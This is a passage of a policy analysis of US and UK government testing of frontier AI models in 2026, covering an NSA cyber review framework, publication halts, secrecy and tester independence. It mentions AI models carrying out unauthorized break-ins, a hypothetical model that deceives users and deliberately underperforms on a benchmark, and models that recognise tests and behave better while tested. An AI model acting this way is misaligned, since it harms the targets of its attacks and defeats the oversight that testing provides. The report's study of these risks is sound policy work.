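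Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 8 July that the US center did the testing and that OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. OpenAI then announced that it would release the model to the public on 9 July. A source told Axios that the administration had approved the release. A White House official denied this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release a model.

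The trial run differed from the order in two ways. Civilian testers, whom the order does not mention, examined the model, and they did some of their testing after approved customers had access. The official's denial accurately describes the order but is less convincing about June, when, at the government's request, a company gave up the release it wanted and widened access only after further tests and meetings.

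The choice of early customers soon caused a dispute. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* described Gold Eagle, an administration effort to implement the order, as "something closer to a gating mechanism" than a voluntary request. Sacks had welcomed the order in June, but when Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, he warned that other countries would not follow American rules "if we bog ourselves down".

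### The framework of August 2026

On 3 August a White House official announced that the framework was complete and had met its deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, officials went through the final version with those three companies and others, including Meta and Nvidia, but did not publish it. Outsiders know about it mostly from people who attended the briefings or heard about them.

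Those people told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August that a covered model must be closed, have state-of-the-art capabilities and present national security risks. The framework apparently does not define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk" clearly. It also departs from the order, which ties the label to hacking ability alone and does not distinguish between open and closed models. "National security risks" could include much more than hacking. Officials may have wanted that flexibility, or they may equally have meant the phrase as shorthand for the classified threshold.

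The sources also described the procedure during the 30 days:

- The model stays in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who uses it.
- The developer's own employees have limited access to it.
- Officials from several offices carry out the review.
- The government prefers versions as close to public release as possible over early ones.

The preference for finished models has a sound technical reason, since the early version of o1 that testers received in 2024 had trouble using tools. Testing a finished model gives a more accurate result but leaves the developer less time to fix what the testers find. It also weakens Sacks's argument, because it is more likely to delay the launch than testing an early version, which a company can easily share while it keeps working.

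Limits on employees' access would extend the review to a company's internal use of its own models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes such use as a blind spot in many earlier proposals for governing AI. But the limits would apply only during the review period. A company could have used the model internally for months before handing it over, and an unreleased OpenAI model had played a part in that summer's break-in at the AI company Hugging Face.

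Because the framework excludes open models, it also excludes the Chinese models that most worry Washington. The practical loss may be limited, because a Chinese developer would probably not give the NSA a month with an unreleased model anyway, and the US center can download open models once they are public. The exclusion matters more for American open models, for which a pre-release review would be most useful, since a developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it. The administration also wants these models to spread. On the day it told developers about the exclusion, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was promoting worldwide adoption of American open-source AI, as Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) noted. Some makers of open models still disliked being left out, because they feared that customers would prefer closed models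 that appeared to have government approval.

Rozen (2026) pointed out in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* that the framework was finished a few days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems. The incidents made the review look timely, but its classified benchmark measures only how well a model can hack, not how likely it is to attack targets without authorization.

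Little is known about the framework's use since then. On 27 August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said that the agency wanted "access to all the models" and was talking to frontier developers. He did not name the companies or say whether any had supplied an unreleased model. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) concluded that his remarks did not show that the program was fully running. In September the agency was still helping to implement the order, according to Defense One (2026). The NSA is not publicly known to have designated any model, but this is weak evidence that it has not done so, because the threshold and the results can stay secret.

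### A dangerous model below the hacking threshold

A hypothetical case shows where the review ends. Suppose an American company finishes a closed model that gives expert help with dangerous biology and tends to deceive its users, for instance by reporting safety checks it never ran. Its hacking ability is good but falls just short of the NSA's threshold.

Under the order, this model would not be a covered frontier model. The benchmark measures neither biology nor deception, so the result would be the same however dangerous the model was in those areas. Officials might try to include it under the broader phrase "national security risks", but the order authorizes the framework for models that qualify through their cyber capabilities. The company would have no reason to expect a 30-day review.

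The score might also be wrong. The threshold works only if the model tries its best, and a model that deceives its users may also do badly on the test on purpose. Even a review meant to measure only hacking ability therefore needs some tests for deception. It is not publicly known whether the NSA runs any.

Other checks could apply to the model, each with its own condition:

| Check | Biology | Deception | Condition |
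|---|---|---|---|
| NSA benchmark | No | No | The model would have to be a better hacker |
| US center | Yes | Allowed but not required | The developer provides access |
| UK institute | Yes | Yes | The developer provides access |
| White House accord of September 2026 | Only through the company's own controls | Only through the company's own controls | The company signed and keeps its promises |
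| National security memorandum of June 2026 | No specific rule | Yes, in principle | A national security agency adopts the model |

The US center is the most likely of these to examine the biology, since NIST lists biosecurity among the risks the center should focus on. The NSA might also take part, since *US to evaluate upcoming models* reports that the interagency taskforce TRAINS, which includes the NSA, carries out tests under the center's agreements. But the center had announced agreements with only five developers by May 2026, and Meta was not one of them.

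Whether the center looked for the deception would depend on its staff. If the same model came from a Chinese company, searching for hidden bad behavior would clearly be part of the center's job. For an American model, staff would have to argue that deception is a "demonstrable" risk to national security. The UK institute has tested models for sabotage and would probably look for the deception, but a developer can leave the institute out of pre-release testing, as Anthropic reportedly did with Mythos 5.1.

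OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026, according to *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord's voluntary commitments concern internal controls, audits and board oversight. It does not involve a government test. The commitments may lead a company to find the problem itself, but this brings back the reliance on developers' own checks that government testing was supposed to reduce.

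The memorandum, which Trump signed three days after the order, requires national security agencies to ensure that the AI systems they adopt are designed to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". A deceptive model should fail that standard, but the standard applies only to systems those agencies adopt, so the company could still sell the model to other customers.

If the company then improves the model's hacking until it passes the threshold, the NSA's director would designate it. If the company agreed to share the model, officials could also test its biology skills and its honesty during the same 30 days, because the order does not limit them to hacking tests, though the framework may limit how they use the model. They would then discover a biological danger because the model's hacking ability had triggered the review, although skill in hacking and skill in biology need not develop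 together.

### Whether the NSA should judge by its own standard

Some critics object to leaving this review with an intelligence agency at all. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of a bill to create a civilian-led system, told Nolan that AI governance belongs where it can "be seen and questioned". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Mingyan Liu's criticism in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) is narrower. Liu accepts most of the order but objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and that no outside party with the right expertise can catch a mistake.

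Such a mistake could be made in good faith. If the benchmark rewards models for finding flaws in isolated programs, but real intrusions depend more on moving through a network unnoticed, a model could score low and still be a capable intruder. An agency that designed and trusts the test would find the low score reassuring. Developers might never see the tasks, so they could not point out the error.

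Liu somewhat overstates the NSA's control over the standard, since three departments build the benchmark together and other officials advise. But they all work for the same administration, and the text gives none of them a veto over the director's determination.

Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centers as outside assessors. These centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, work for the government under long-term contracts. They have secure facilities and relevant staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers they would assess. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. Liu also wants NIST to consult the NSA and CISA and publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organization does.

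The assessors would be more independent of AI companies than of the NSA. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would appoint them, and Liu lists their existing ties to the benchmarking agencies as an advantage. They could catch technical errors, but they might hesitate to tell an important client that its whole approach was wrong. Liu admits that the proposal would also take time. It would cause less delay if the assessors checked the benchmark before any model arrived, because that work would use none of the 30 days.

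The technical case for classified testing by the NSA is strong. The agency's staff know how real attackers get into defended networks. Public hacking tests cannot draw on that knowledge, and even the UK institute's difficult simulated networks had no active defenders. A classified test could include unpublished flaws and methods that the United States or its adversaries use. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) noted that publishing such tasks could give attackers a roadmap for improving their own systems. Like other private benchmarks, a secret test also keeps its answers out of training data.

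The NSA has its own interest in the models it reviews. According to New York Times reporting cited by Defense One, the agency was using versions of Mythos to test the defenses of US military networks and evaluating how well the model finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. This work gives its staff practical knowledge of what such models can do. But it also means the agency uses the ability it is supposed to judge as a danger, and a designation can give it early access to another such model. There is no evidence that this has influenced a decision, which is why an outside check would be useful.

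The argument for secrecy rules out publishing the test, but it doesn't rule out Liu's proposal, because the assessors would have security clearances and the tasks would stay classified. The NSA can let qualified people outside the agency check whether its benchmark measures what it should while keeping its knowledge of attacks secret.

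## What the public is allowed to see

The NSA's benchmark is classified, but both governments also withhold a lot of unclassified information about AI testing. The testers sometimes publish a full report, as they did for the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in 2024. For other tests, the public gets only a few lines in the developer's system card, which describes a new model's abilities and risks, and for many it gets nothing.

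System cards are a poor substitute for a government report because the company decides what goes into them. OpenAI, for example, left the government's results out of its system card for o1. A company also has a reason to quote only the findings that make its model look safe.

Since the renamings, the two countries have differed most in what they publish about leading American models:

| Subject | UK institute since February 2025 | US center since June 2025 |
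|---|---|---|
| Leading American models | Reports on named models | Mainly scores inside reports on Chinese models |
| Chinese models | Reports on named models | Reports on named models, two of them after the June 2026 halt |
| Biology | Mostly pooled results without model names | Safeguard tests of a Chinese model |
| Which models it has tested | No full list | A total only |
| Problems in its own testing | Incident report, cheating study | Cheating study |

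### What the UK institute publishes and withholds

The UK institute set limits on what it would publish a year before it added "Security" to its name. AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (February 2024) says the institute will publish "a select portion" of its results, with restrictions on proprietary, sensitive and national security information. The institute kept the details of its methods confidential so that nobody could use them to manipulate the tests.

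At first the institute also hid which models it had tested. In May 2024 it published results on five models, labeled red, purple, green, blue and yellow. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) noted that nobody outside the institute knew which models these were, or whether it had access to the latest versions. Six months later, its joint report with the US center identified the tested model as Claude.

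The February 2024 paper also included an experiment on bias, a subject that ministers later excluded. Researchers asked a model to recommend careers to invented teenagers. When a teenager who liked French and history had affluent parents, the model suggested becoming a diplomat 93% of the time. When the parents were less affluent, it suggested this 13% of the time and usually recommended becoming a historian. The institute had prepared the experiment as a demonstration for the Bletchley summit and did not name the model, so it was quite different from a pre-release test. But it is the clearest example of a kind of result that the public lost through the renaming.

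In other areas the institute has become more open. In 2026 it published hacking results for Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 by name. It also published its finding about GPT-6 Astra's unauthorized attacks in simulations, which OpenAI is unlikely to have wanted publicized. The institute disclosed its own accident of July 2026 as well.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, gives enough detail for readers to judge its comparison of American and Chinese models. The institute gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. It warned that it had probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it had not tried to maximise their performance.

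AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025 pooled results from different systems and avoided comparing particular models or developers. It also left out the details of high-risk tasks to prevent misuse. This allowed AISI to release biology findings of the sort it had withheld in 2024. For example, non-experts who used AI models had 4.7 times the odds of writing feasible instructions for viral recovery, a laboratory procedure that yields live virus, compared with people who had only the internet.

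Pooling results, however, keeps the public from learning how each model did. AISI found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart, but didn't name them. A hospital or bank choosing between those models would want to know which was which, and so would a legislator wondering whether one company was neglecting safeguards.

The institute's fuller results go to readers other than the public. According to the UK Government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), the institute's findings inform its work with AI companies, national security partners and foreign counterparts. The government said it published the trends report to promote transparency and public trust.

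Ministers have been less open about which companies cooperate with the institute. Google DeepMind had given the institute early access to Gemini 3, and a member of Parliament asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. Kanishka Narayan, a junior technology minister, replied on 14 January 2026 that the government gives no "running commentary" on which models it tests or can access. The reason given was "commercial and security sensitivities", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

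Security is a weak reason for not answering this question. It concerned pre-release access to models that were already public, so an answer would not have revealed a secret launch or a method of attack. It would mainly have shown which companies had not cooperated. Ministers may fear that embarrassing a company would make it less willing to share its next model. That is a real constraint because access is voluntary, but it is a commercial and diplomatic reason for silence, not a security one.

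### The June 2026 halt in the United States

The US center's published material had begun to shrink before anyone reported an order to stop publishing. In May 2026 the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about the new testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft, and gave no explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that Trump administration officials had told the center to stop publishing reports on its model reviews while the government put the June executive order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes the Journal's account. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was one of the officials who gave the instruction. The center could still test models and work with other agencies. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump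 administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, described the halted reports as covering "the capabilities of leading AI models".

The reported background was growing concern that people could use advanced models, including Mythos, for cyberattacks or biological weapons. A White House spokeswoman told the Journal only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda. There may also have been rivalry inside the government, since some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that the center was already doing.

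The timing makes the security explanation plausible, because Mythos Preview had alarmed officials that spring. But the UK institute had by then published its own hacking results for the same model, including the number of simulated attacks the model completed. The US and UK governments faced the same risk and drew opposite conclusions about publishing, so a focus on security does not by itself lead a government to withhold results.

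### Reports on Chinese models continued

The halt has not applied to every model. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, a week after the Journal's report. CAISI (2026) finished assessing the model on 8 July, and NIST published the assessment on 17 July. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 came out on 23 July and was updated on 12 August. Both assessments first appeared before the White House announced on 3 August that the framework was complete, so the end of the reported pause does not explain their publication.

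So the halt did not stop reports on foreign models from being published, at least that summer. It is not publicly known whether the instruction exempted them or officials approved each one. An exemption would fit America's AI Action Plan, which calls for publishing such assessments "as appropriate".

The center's choices about what to publish fit the reported fear of misuse less well. The center told the public where GLM-5.2's refusals were weak, and anyone can download that model, so a criminal could use the information the same day. A high hacking score for Mythos Preview would have been much less useful to a criminal, because Anthropic kept that model from the public. The center published scores for Mythos Preview anyway, as a comparison in the GLM-5.2 report.

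Part of this is reasonable. Businesses need a warning about a model they might install, and secrecy would not allow time for a repair, because nobody can recall copies of an open model. But the same argument would apply to an American open model. The administration's wish to show that Chinese models are inferior and risky explains the pattern better than danger does.

The halt also changed less than the headlines suggested. Every full model assessment the center is known to have published between its renaming and June 2026 dealt with Chinese models, and the public already saw little of its tests of American ones. The instruction made that practice a rule just when a report on an American model would have been most valuable.

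The US government's secrecy about AI testing also predates the security turn. In October 2024, about 40 researchers spent two days attacking AI systems in an exercise organized through NIST and found 139 new ways to break them. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* reports that the results were never published and attributes this to politics rather than fear of attackers.

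### Questions from Congress

Members of Congress from both parties objected to the halt. In a 26 June letter to Cairncross and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, the Republican senator Budd supported the NSA's part in testing but wanted the agency to work alongside the center. He argued that publishing findings helps later researchers and the companies that build tests, and so would strengthen the American industry the administration wanted to protect.

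On 13 August Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, sent Commerce Secretary Lutnick a sharper letter. Khanna (2026) asked for the specific justification for blocking the reports and removing the documents on testing agreements, and set a deadline of 1 September. He also complained that the center no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, and asked whether it would test for them in future.

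Khanna was right that those findings had disappeared, but the June halt cannot be the cause, because the center had already left them out of its assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published on 1 May. The center may have stopped running the test, or it may have run it and withheld the results. These would be different failures, and the letter's last question was a sensible way to find out which had happened.

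The Associated Press (AP) returned to the subject on 8 November, in a story that ABC News carried as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). The story said the center had stopped publishing its research. That was too broad, because two assessments had come out in July. The center also published draft guidance on testing methods later in November. The White House did not respond to the AP's specific questions about the center.

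### The unpublished framework and the lawsuit

The August 2026 framework is not classified, so keeping it secret is harder to defend than keeping a classified test secret. A White House official acknowledged on 3 August that the rules were unclassified but said this did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". By then, officials had discussed the rules with several AI companies.

Four days later Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, filed requests under the Freedom of Information Act, the law that gives the public a right to many federal records. It sent them to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. It asked for the framework's text, the names of the participating companies, the terms and the legal authority, but not for the NSA's benchmark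 or threshold.

Protect Democracy (2026) stated in a sworn declaration that neither the Treasury nor the Commerce bureau had acknowledged the requests by 1 September. The group sued that day. Its lawyers argued in the *Complaint* (2026) that Congress cannot oversee a program whose terms it has not seen, and that a company left out of the program cannot learn why. They added that safety researchers could not tell whether the government's review looked for the kind of break-in that OpenAI's models had carried out at Hugging Face in July.

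The complaint is advocacy, and it describes the government as "deciding which models may be released", a power the executive order does not grant. The narrow request is the stronger part of the case, because an attacker would learn little from a list of participating companies or the legal basis for a voluntary program.

The science office soon produced 132 pages, almost all of them blanked out, according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. They showed little more than that Kratsios and Ethan Klein, the government's chief technology officer, had taken part in the correspondence. Deana El-Mallawany, the group's lead lawyer, told Marcus that such secrecy was "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse" and for avoidable mistakes.

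The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the Office of the National Cyber Director later wrote to the group refusing to release key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The refusal may be lawful, because American law lets agencies withhold some unclassified records, including certain internal deliberations and companies' trade secrets. Those exceptions could cover drafts and emails. They seem unlikely to cover the finished rules as a whole, although they might cover parts of the text.

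### What secrecy can protect

Publishing a working jailbreak or an unpatched software flaw helps attackers immediately, while publishing a success rate helps them much less. Knowing how often Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack does not give a criminal the model or the attack. The score might show which model is worth stealing or tricking, but developers already advertise their models' abilities.

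Publishing test results is harder to do safely in biology, because even a general statement about which laboratory steps a model can help with might guide someone who is stuck. The UK institute's choice to pool its biology results and omit the riskiest tasks is therefore easier to justify than it would be for hacking scores.

Secrecy also protects the tests. A developer that knows the questions could train a model on the answers, or train it to refuse or fail those particular tasks so that it looks harmless. Descriptions of tests could also end up in future models' training data, which might help those models recognize a test and behave better than usual.

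These are good reasons to keep tasks private, but testers can do that and still publish scores, as the UK institute did with its hacking challenges in 2024. Outsiders had to trust that the private challenges were sound, but that takes less trust than accepting a test whose results they never see.

### Errors and ignored warnings

Publication has already helped outsiders find weak points in government testing. Because the figures are public, anyone can spot the conflicting hacking scores in the o1 report, and The Decoder was able to challenge the center's chart of how far China lags. Reviewers with security clearances might catch such mistakes in a secret test, but there are fewer of them, and they may share the testers' assumptions.

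A warning is even harder for the public to trace than an error. If the US center told a company that its model gave real help with a biological weapon, and the company released the model unchanged, the launch would look the same to the public as if the center had found nothing or had never tested the model. Legislators deciding whether voluntary testing is enough need to know which of these happened. They could find out in secret briefings, if the government holds them.

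The Associated Press compared AI testing with car safety, where a federal agency crashes cars into walls and shares the data with the public. The comparison works well for some AI tests, such as those that measure how easily a stranger can hijack an AI agent. A company that lets an agent read its email needs that information, much as a driver needs to know how a car protects its passengers. The comparison works badly for biology tests because their results, unlike crash ratings, could help someone make a weapon.

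Protect Democracy offered a closer precedent, the Hugging Face break-in. On 26 August, about six weeks after the incident, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on what had happened and why its safeguards had failed. The same day, the independent evaluators METR and Redwood Research published their own analysis, based on about 1,300 records of agents' activity. People can evidently discuss a serious AI attack publicly and in detail soon afterwards. But disclosure was easier in this case because the world already knew about the attack and OpenAI had invited the evaluators in.

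### Delayed and redacted reports

A long-standing compromise in software security is for a researcher who finds a flaw to tell the maker privately, allow time for a repair and then publish. In September 2025 the UK institute and the National Cyber Security Centre explored how far this approach could work for AI safeguards, according to the institute. It suits jailbreaks of closed models, which the developer can fix on its own servers. Delaying publication achieves less for open models, because users can keep running the old copy.

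A long delay also makes the information less useful. The UK institute measured the hacking gap between open and closed models during 2025 but did not reveal it until July 2026. The measurement still helped readers see a trend, but it came too late for anyone deciding in 2025 which model to install or how soon to strengthen a network. New models arrive every few weeks or months, so a report delayed by half a year may describe a product few people still use.

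Redaction can preserve much more if the people doing it want to inform readers. The joint reports of 2024 left out the most sensitive details but still gave outsiders plenty to debate. The science office's 132-page release also counts as redacted.

Governments could publish a short record of each test even when they withhold the scores. It could list the model, the areas tested, the dates, whether the testers reported a serious problem before release, and whether the developer fixed it. This would not reveal the test tasks or methods. If naming an area would point attackers to an unfixed flaw, the testers could withhold that entry until the developer fixed the flaw or a set deadline passed, so that a company could not keep a warning secret by ignoring it.

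## Who controls, funds and staffs the testers

Even a short public record of each test is useful only if the testers are free to include unwelcome findings. A developer may not want customers to learn of an unfixed flaw. Ministers may want that developer to invest in their country, and an intelligence agency may want to keep the flaw secret for its own use. Both governments placed their testers inside a ministry in 2023, so neither body has had the independence of a court or a central bank. Since 2025 the US center has lost much of what independence it had, while the UK institute's position has changed less.

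### Four kinds of independence

A testing body can be independent in one way and dependent in another. Four kinds of independence matter here:

- **From elected leaders.** Politicians may set the mandate, but they do not decide what a test finds, whether the public hears of it, or who loses a job over it.
- **From developers.** A company cannot avoid a test by refusing access, or soften the result with money, contracts or jobs.
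- **From security agencies.** Intelligence and defense agencies may advise, but the testers control the test and the result.
- **In money and staff.** The body has enough secure funding, computing power and skilled people to do the work itself.

The ratings below are rough judgments.

| Independence | UK institute before 2025 | UK institute since | US center before 2025 | US center since |
|---|---|---|---|---|
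| From elected leaders | Low | Low, and now closer to the prime minister | Moderate | Low |
| From developers | Low | Low, with more commercial ties | Low | Low, though the government puts more pressure on developers |
| From security agencies | Fairly high | Fairly high, with closer partnerships | Fairly high | Low for hacking |
| In money and staff | High | High | Low | Low, with no permanent head |

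### British ministers and the UK institute

The UK institute started in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and some descriptions still place it there. Andy Burnham dissolved that department in July 2026, soon after he became prime minister, and moved the institute into a new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, oversees the institute. Burnham was reorganizing much of the government at the time, so the institute's security label was not the reason for the move.

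Ministers have never needed a vote in Parliament to change the institute. They created it by announcement, and Kyle renamed it and excluded the study of bias from its work in the same way. Nobody has shown that a minister changed or blocked a test result. The institute has published findings that embarrassed large developers and an account of its own accident in July 2026. This is some evidence that it can publish freely, although outsiders would probably not hear about a report that ministers had blocked.

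The UK institute's leadership has also been steadier than the American center's. Ian Hogarth chaired the original taskforce in 2023 and was still chair when Kyle announced the institute's new name.

### The US center's missing director

The US center's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, four months before the renaming. She had held the post for a year and reached the testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Insurance Journal (2025). The director of NIST, Laurie Locascio, had stepped down at the start of the year, so neither the center nor its parent agency had a permanent head.

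Reports of firings followed within two weeks. Fortune (2025) quoted Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, warning against "thoughtlessly crippling the only office protecting us against catastrophe". The threat to the office came from broad budget cuts rather than a decision about AI testing. NIST still had many temporary managers when Lutnick gave the center its new mandate. A NIST (2025) presentation from that June lists acting heads of finance, the legal office and standards coordination, among others.

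In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead the center, and replaced him within days. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that the department picked someone else while Burns was still onboarding. A department official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve. According to MeriTalk's summary of a Washington Post report, Burns had to resign after the White House realized that he had worked for Anthropic. His public career profile showed him at Anthropic from December 2024, so officials could easily have checked this before offering him the job.

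Anthropic was in open conflict with the administration at the time. Talks about how the Pentagon could use the company's models in classified settings had broken down earlier that year, and lawsuits had followed. The government had also labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) called this unprecedented, because the government usually reserves the label for foreign adversaries.

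It was reasonable to hesitate over Burns because he would have judged the products of a very recent employer and its rivals. But a director can stay out of decisions about a former employer, and the department had presumably considered the problem when it chose him. If the Post's account is right, the White House overruled the department on who should run a technical body. The account doesn't make clear whether the White House objected to the conflict of interest or to Anthropic in particular.

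The replacement, Chris Fall, came from research management. He had spent nearly four years at MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government, and had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. He had also held senior posts at the Office of Naval Research. Fall resigned in July 2026, after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment was always meant to be temporary.

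Arvind Raman, who had been sworn in as NIST's director on 30 June, also became acting head of the center. The department expected to name a permanent director "in the coming weeks". It had not done so by 8 November, according to an Associated Press story on ABC News.

The vacancy matters even if Raman is a good manager, because he has a whole agency to run and an acting head cannot easily promise a developer or a job applicant what the center will be doing in a year. The turnover has little to do with the security framing and more to do with the change of administration, general budget cuts and the feud with Anthropic.

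### Informal reporting to the White House

The center is officially part of the Commerce Department. But two former government officials told the Associated Press that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office as well. The two spoke anonymously to protect current staff, and the story does not identify the office.

The evidence for the arrangement is therefore thin, but the arrangement fits what happened earlier in the year. White House officials had shown in June that they could stop the center from publishing reports. They had also followed its tests of GPT-5.6 closely enough to discuss the model's release with OpenAI.

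Critics worry that the White House could politicize decisions about cybersecurity and bioweapons, or have findings altered or muted to suit the technology industry. Nobody has produced an example of an altered finding, but the informal reporting line is a problem in itself because it lets an official ask for a softer conclusion in a phone call. A written reporting line would define what the White House may ask for and leave a record that Congress could review.

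### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a task force on AI, the Super Intelligence Force, and chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (Fortune, 2026) lists as other members Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, the head of the federal personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

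Trump gave the Force the job of coordinating federal work so that America keeps its lead in AI and the technology improves Americans' lives. It will consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. It has no announced role in testing, whether in choosing models, approving reports or directing the US center. Trump's announcement did not change the National Security Agency's power to designate covered models.

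The Force could still affect testing a good deal. Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA, and Bessent's department helps build the classified benchmark. Kupor's office shapes federal hiring rules, which affect whether a testing body can recruit specialists. If the Force settles disputes between departments, it could decide in practice who tests what.

Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described a clash in June between Bessent and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross had not acted urgently enough. A single coordinator might have spared developers some of the confusion.

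When the Associated Press asked about the center in November, the White House replied with a general statement that Trump had formally established the Force. That might suggest that the center now reports to the Force, but the White House might equally have been avoiding the question.

### The case for closeness to the White House

Some people welcome the center's new position because being closer to Trump could give it more prominence and perhaps more money, the Associated Press reported. Their argument has some merit, since powerful officials can overlook even an excellent report from a small office three levels down in the Commerce Department. A president's staff can also make a reluctant company cooperate, as happened with OpenAI and GPT-5.6 in June, and get other agencies to lend experts.

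British experience gives the argument some support. Prime Minister Burnham spoke to a parliamentary committee about keeping AI under human control the day after the institute wrote to him. He may already have favoured this, but few testing bodies get a prime minister's attention so quickly.

The evidence on money is weaker. The UK institute had its large budget years before it moved into the prime minister's office. The US center had $10 million a year in mid-2025 and still had $10 million in November 2026, after months of White House attention.

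Closeness to the president also gives a tester influence, because it can deliver warnings directly, but it can let a presidential aide control the tester by holding back its reports. Defenders of closeness tend to treat these two effects as one. A rule letting the US center send its findings to Congress at the same time, for example, could preserve the direct line without giving an aide that control. In 2026 the center seems to have gained the direct line and come under an aide's control as well.

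### Access that companies can withdraw

Companies give the institutes access to unreleased models voluntarily, as they did before 2025. The UK institute is in a weaker position than its US counterpart because Britain is a smaller market and has fewer ways to punish a company that refuses. When Anthropic reportedly left the UK institute out of pre-release testing of Mythos 5.1, the institute had no formal remedy.

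A tester that wants to see a company's next model has a reason to be lenient, for instance by giving the company extra time to respond. The UK institute's reports on Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra are evidence that it is not generally lenient.

The US government has much more leverage, but the center doesn't control it. In June 2026 Lutnick, whose department houses the center, signed the letter that imposed export controls on Anthropic. The dispute led to the takedown of the company's Fable and Mythos models. Axios described the controls as effectively a licensing regime that could later reach other developers. While Lutnick discussed access to advanced models on the sidelines of the G7 summit, Fall held technical meetings in Washington.

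A developer that sends the center a model without safeguards therefore risks a bad result reaching an official who can restrict its sales. That might make the company more willing to provide access, since refusing would look suspicious. But it might also make its engineers less candid about weaknesses they know of, and testers with a few weeks to examine a model depend on that candor.

### Governments as customers of the companies they test

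Both governments also want to buy or use what these companies make. On the day Kyle announced the UK institute's new name, the government announced a cooperation agreement with Anthropic, made by its Sovereign AI unit rather than the institute. The agreement covers the use of AI in public services and science. Ministers said they wanted more such deals, and they signed one with OpenAI that July.

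These agreements give ministers a stake in the companies' reputations. If the institute found that Claude gave dangerous help to criminals, it would embarrass a government that was promoting Claude for public services. Khlaaf's call for evaluation insulated from industry partnerships was aimed at this sort of arrangement. So far the agreements have had little visible effect on the institute's work. The institute reported in detail how Mythos 5 attacked outsiders, and the government's good relations with Anthropic did not get the institute access to Mythos 5.1.

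The US government's attitude toward Anthropic changed within weeks. The administration had treated the company as a supply chain risk, but by the end of April 2026, Axios reported, the White House was drafting guidance that would let agencies get around that label and use new Anthropic models, including Mythos. The export controls came in June. A government might welcome a bad test result when it is angry with a company, or a good one when it is eager to use the company's product, and either preference makes it a poor judge of whether a report should be published.

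Federal purchasing can also create demand for honest tests, because agencies want to know the faults of products they will have to use. According to NIST, the center has an agreement to support the evaluation of AI by the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for federal agencies. But agencies mostly want to know whether a system will work in their own offices, and may care less about what a criminal could do with the same model elsewhere.

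### Staff who move between testers and developers

Most people who can test frontier models learned how at the companies that build them. The UK institute recruited Jade Leung from OpenAI in 2023 and Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind a few months later, and both became senior leaders at the institute. After leaving the US center, Kelly joined Anthropic, one of the two companies whose testing agreements she had overseen.

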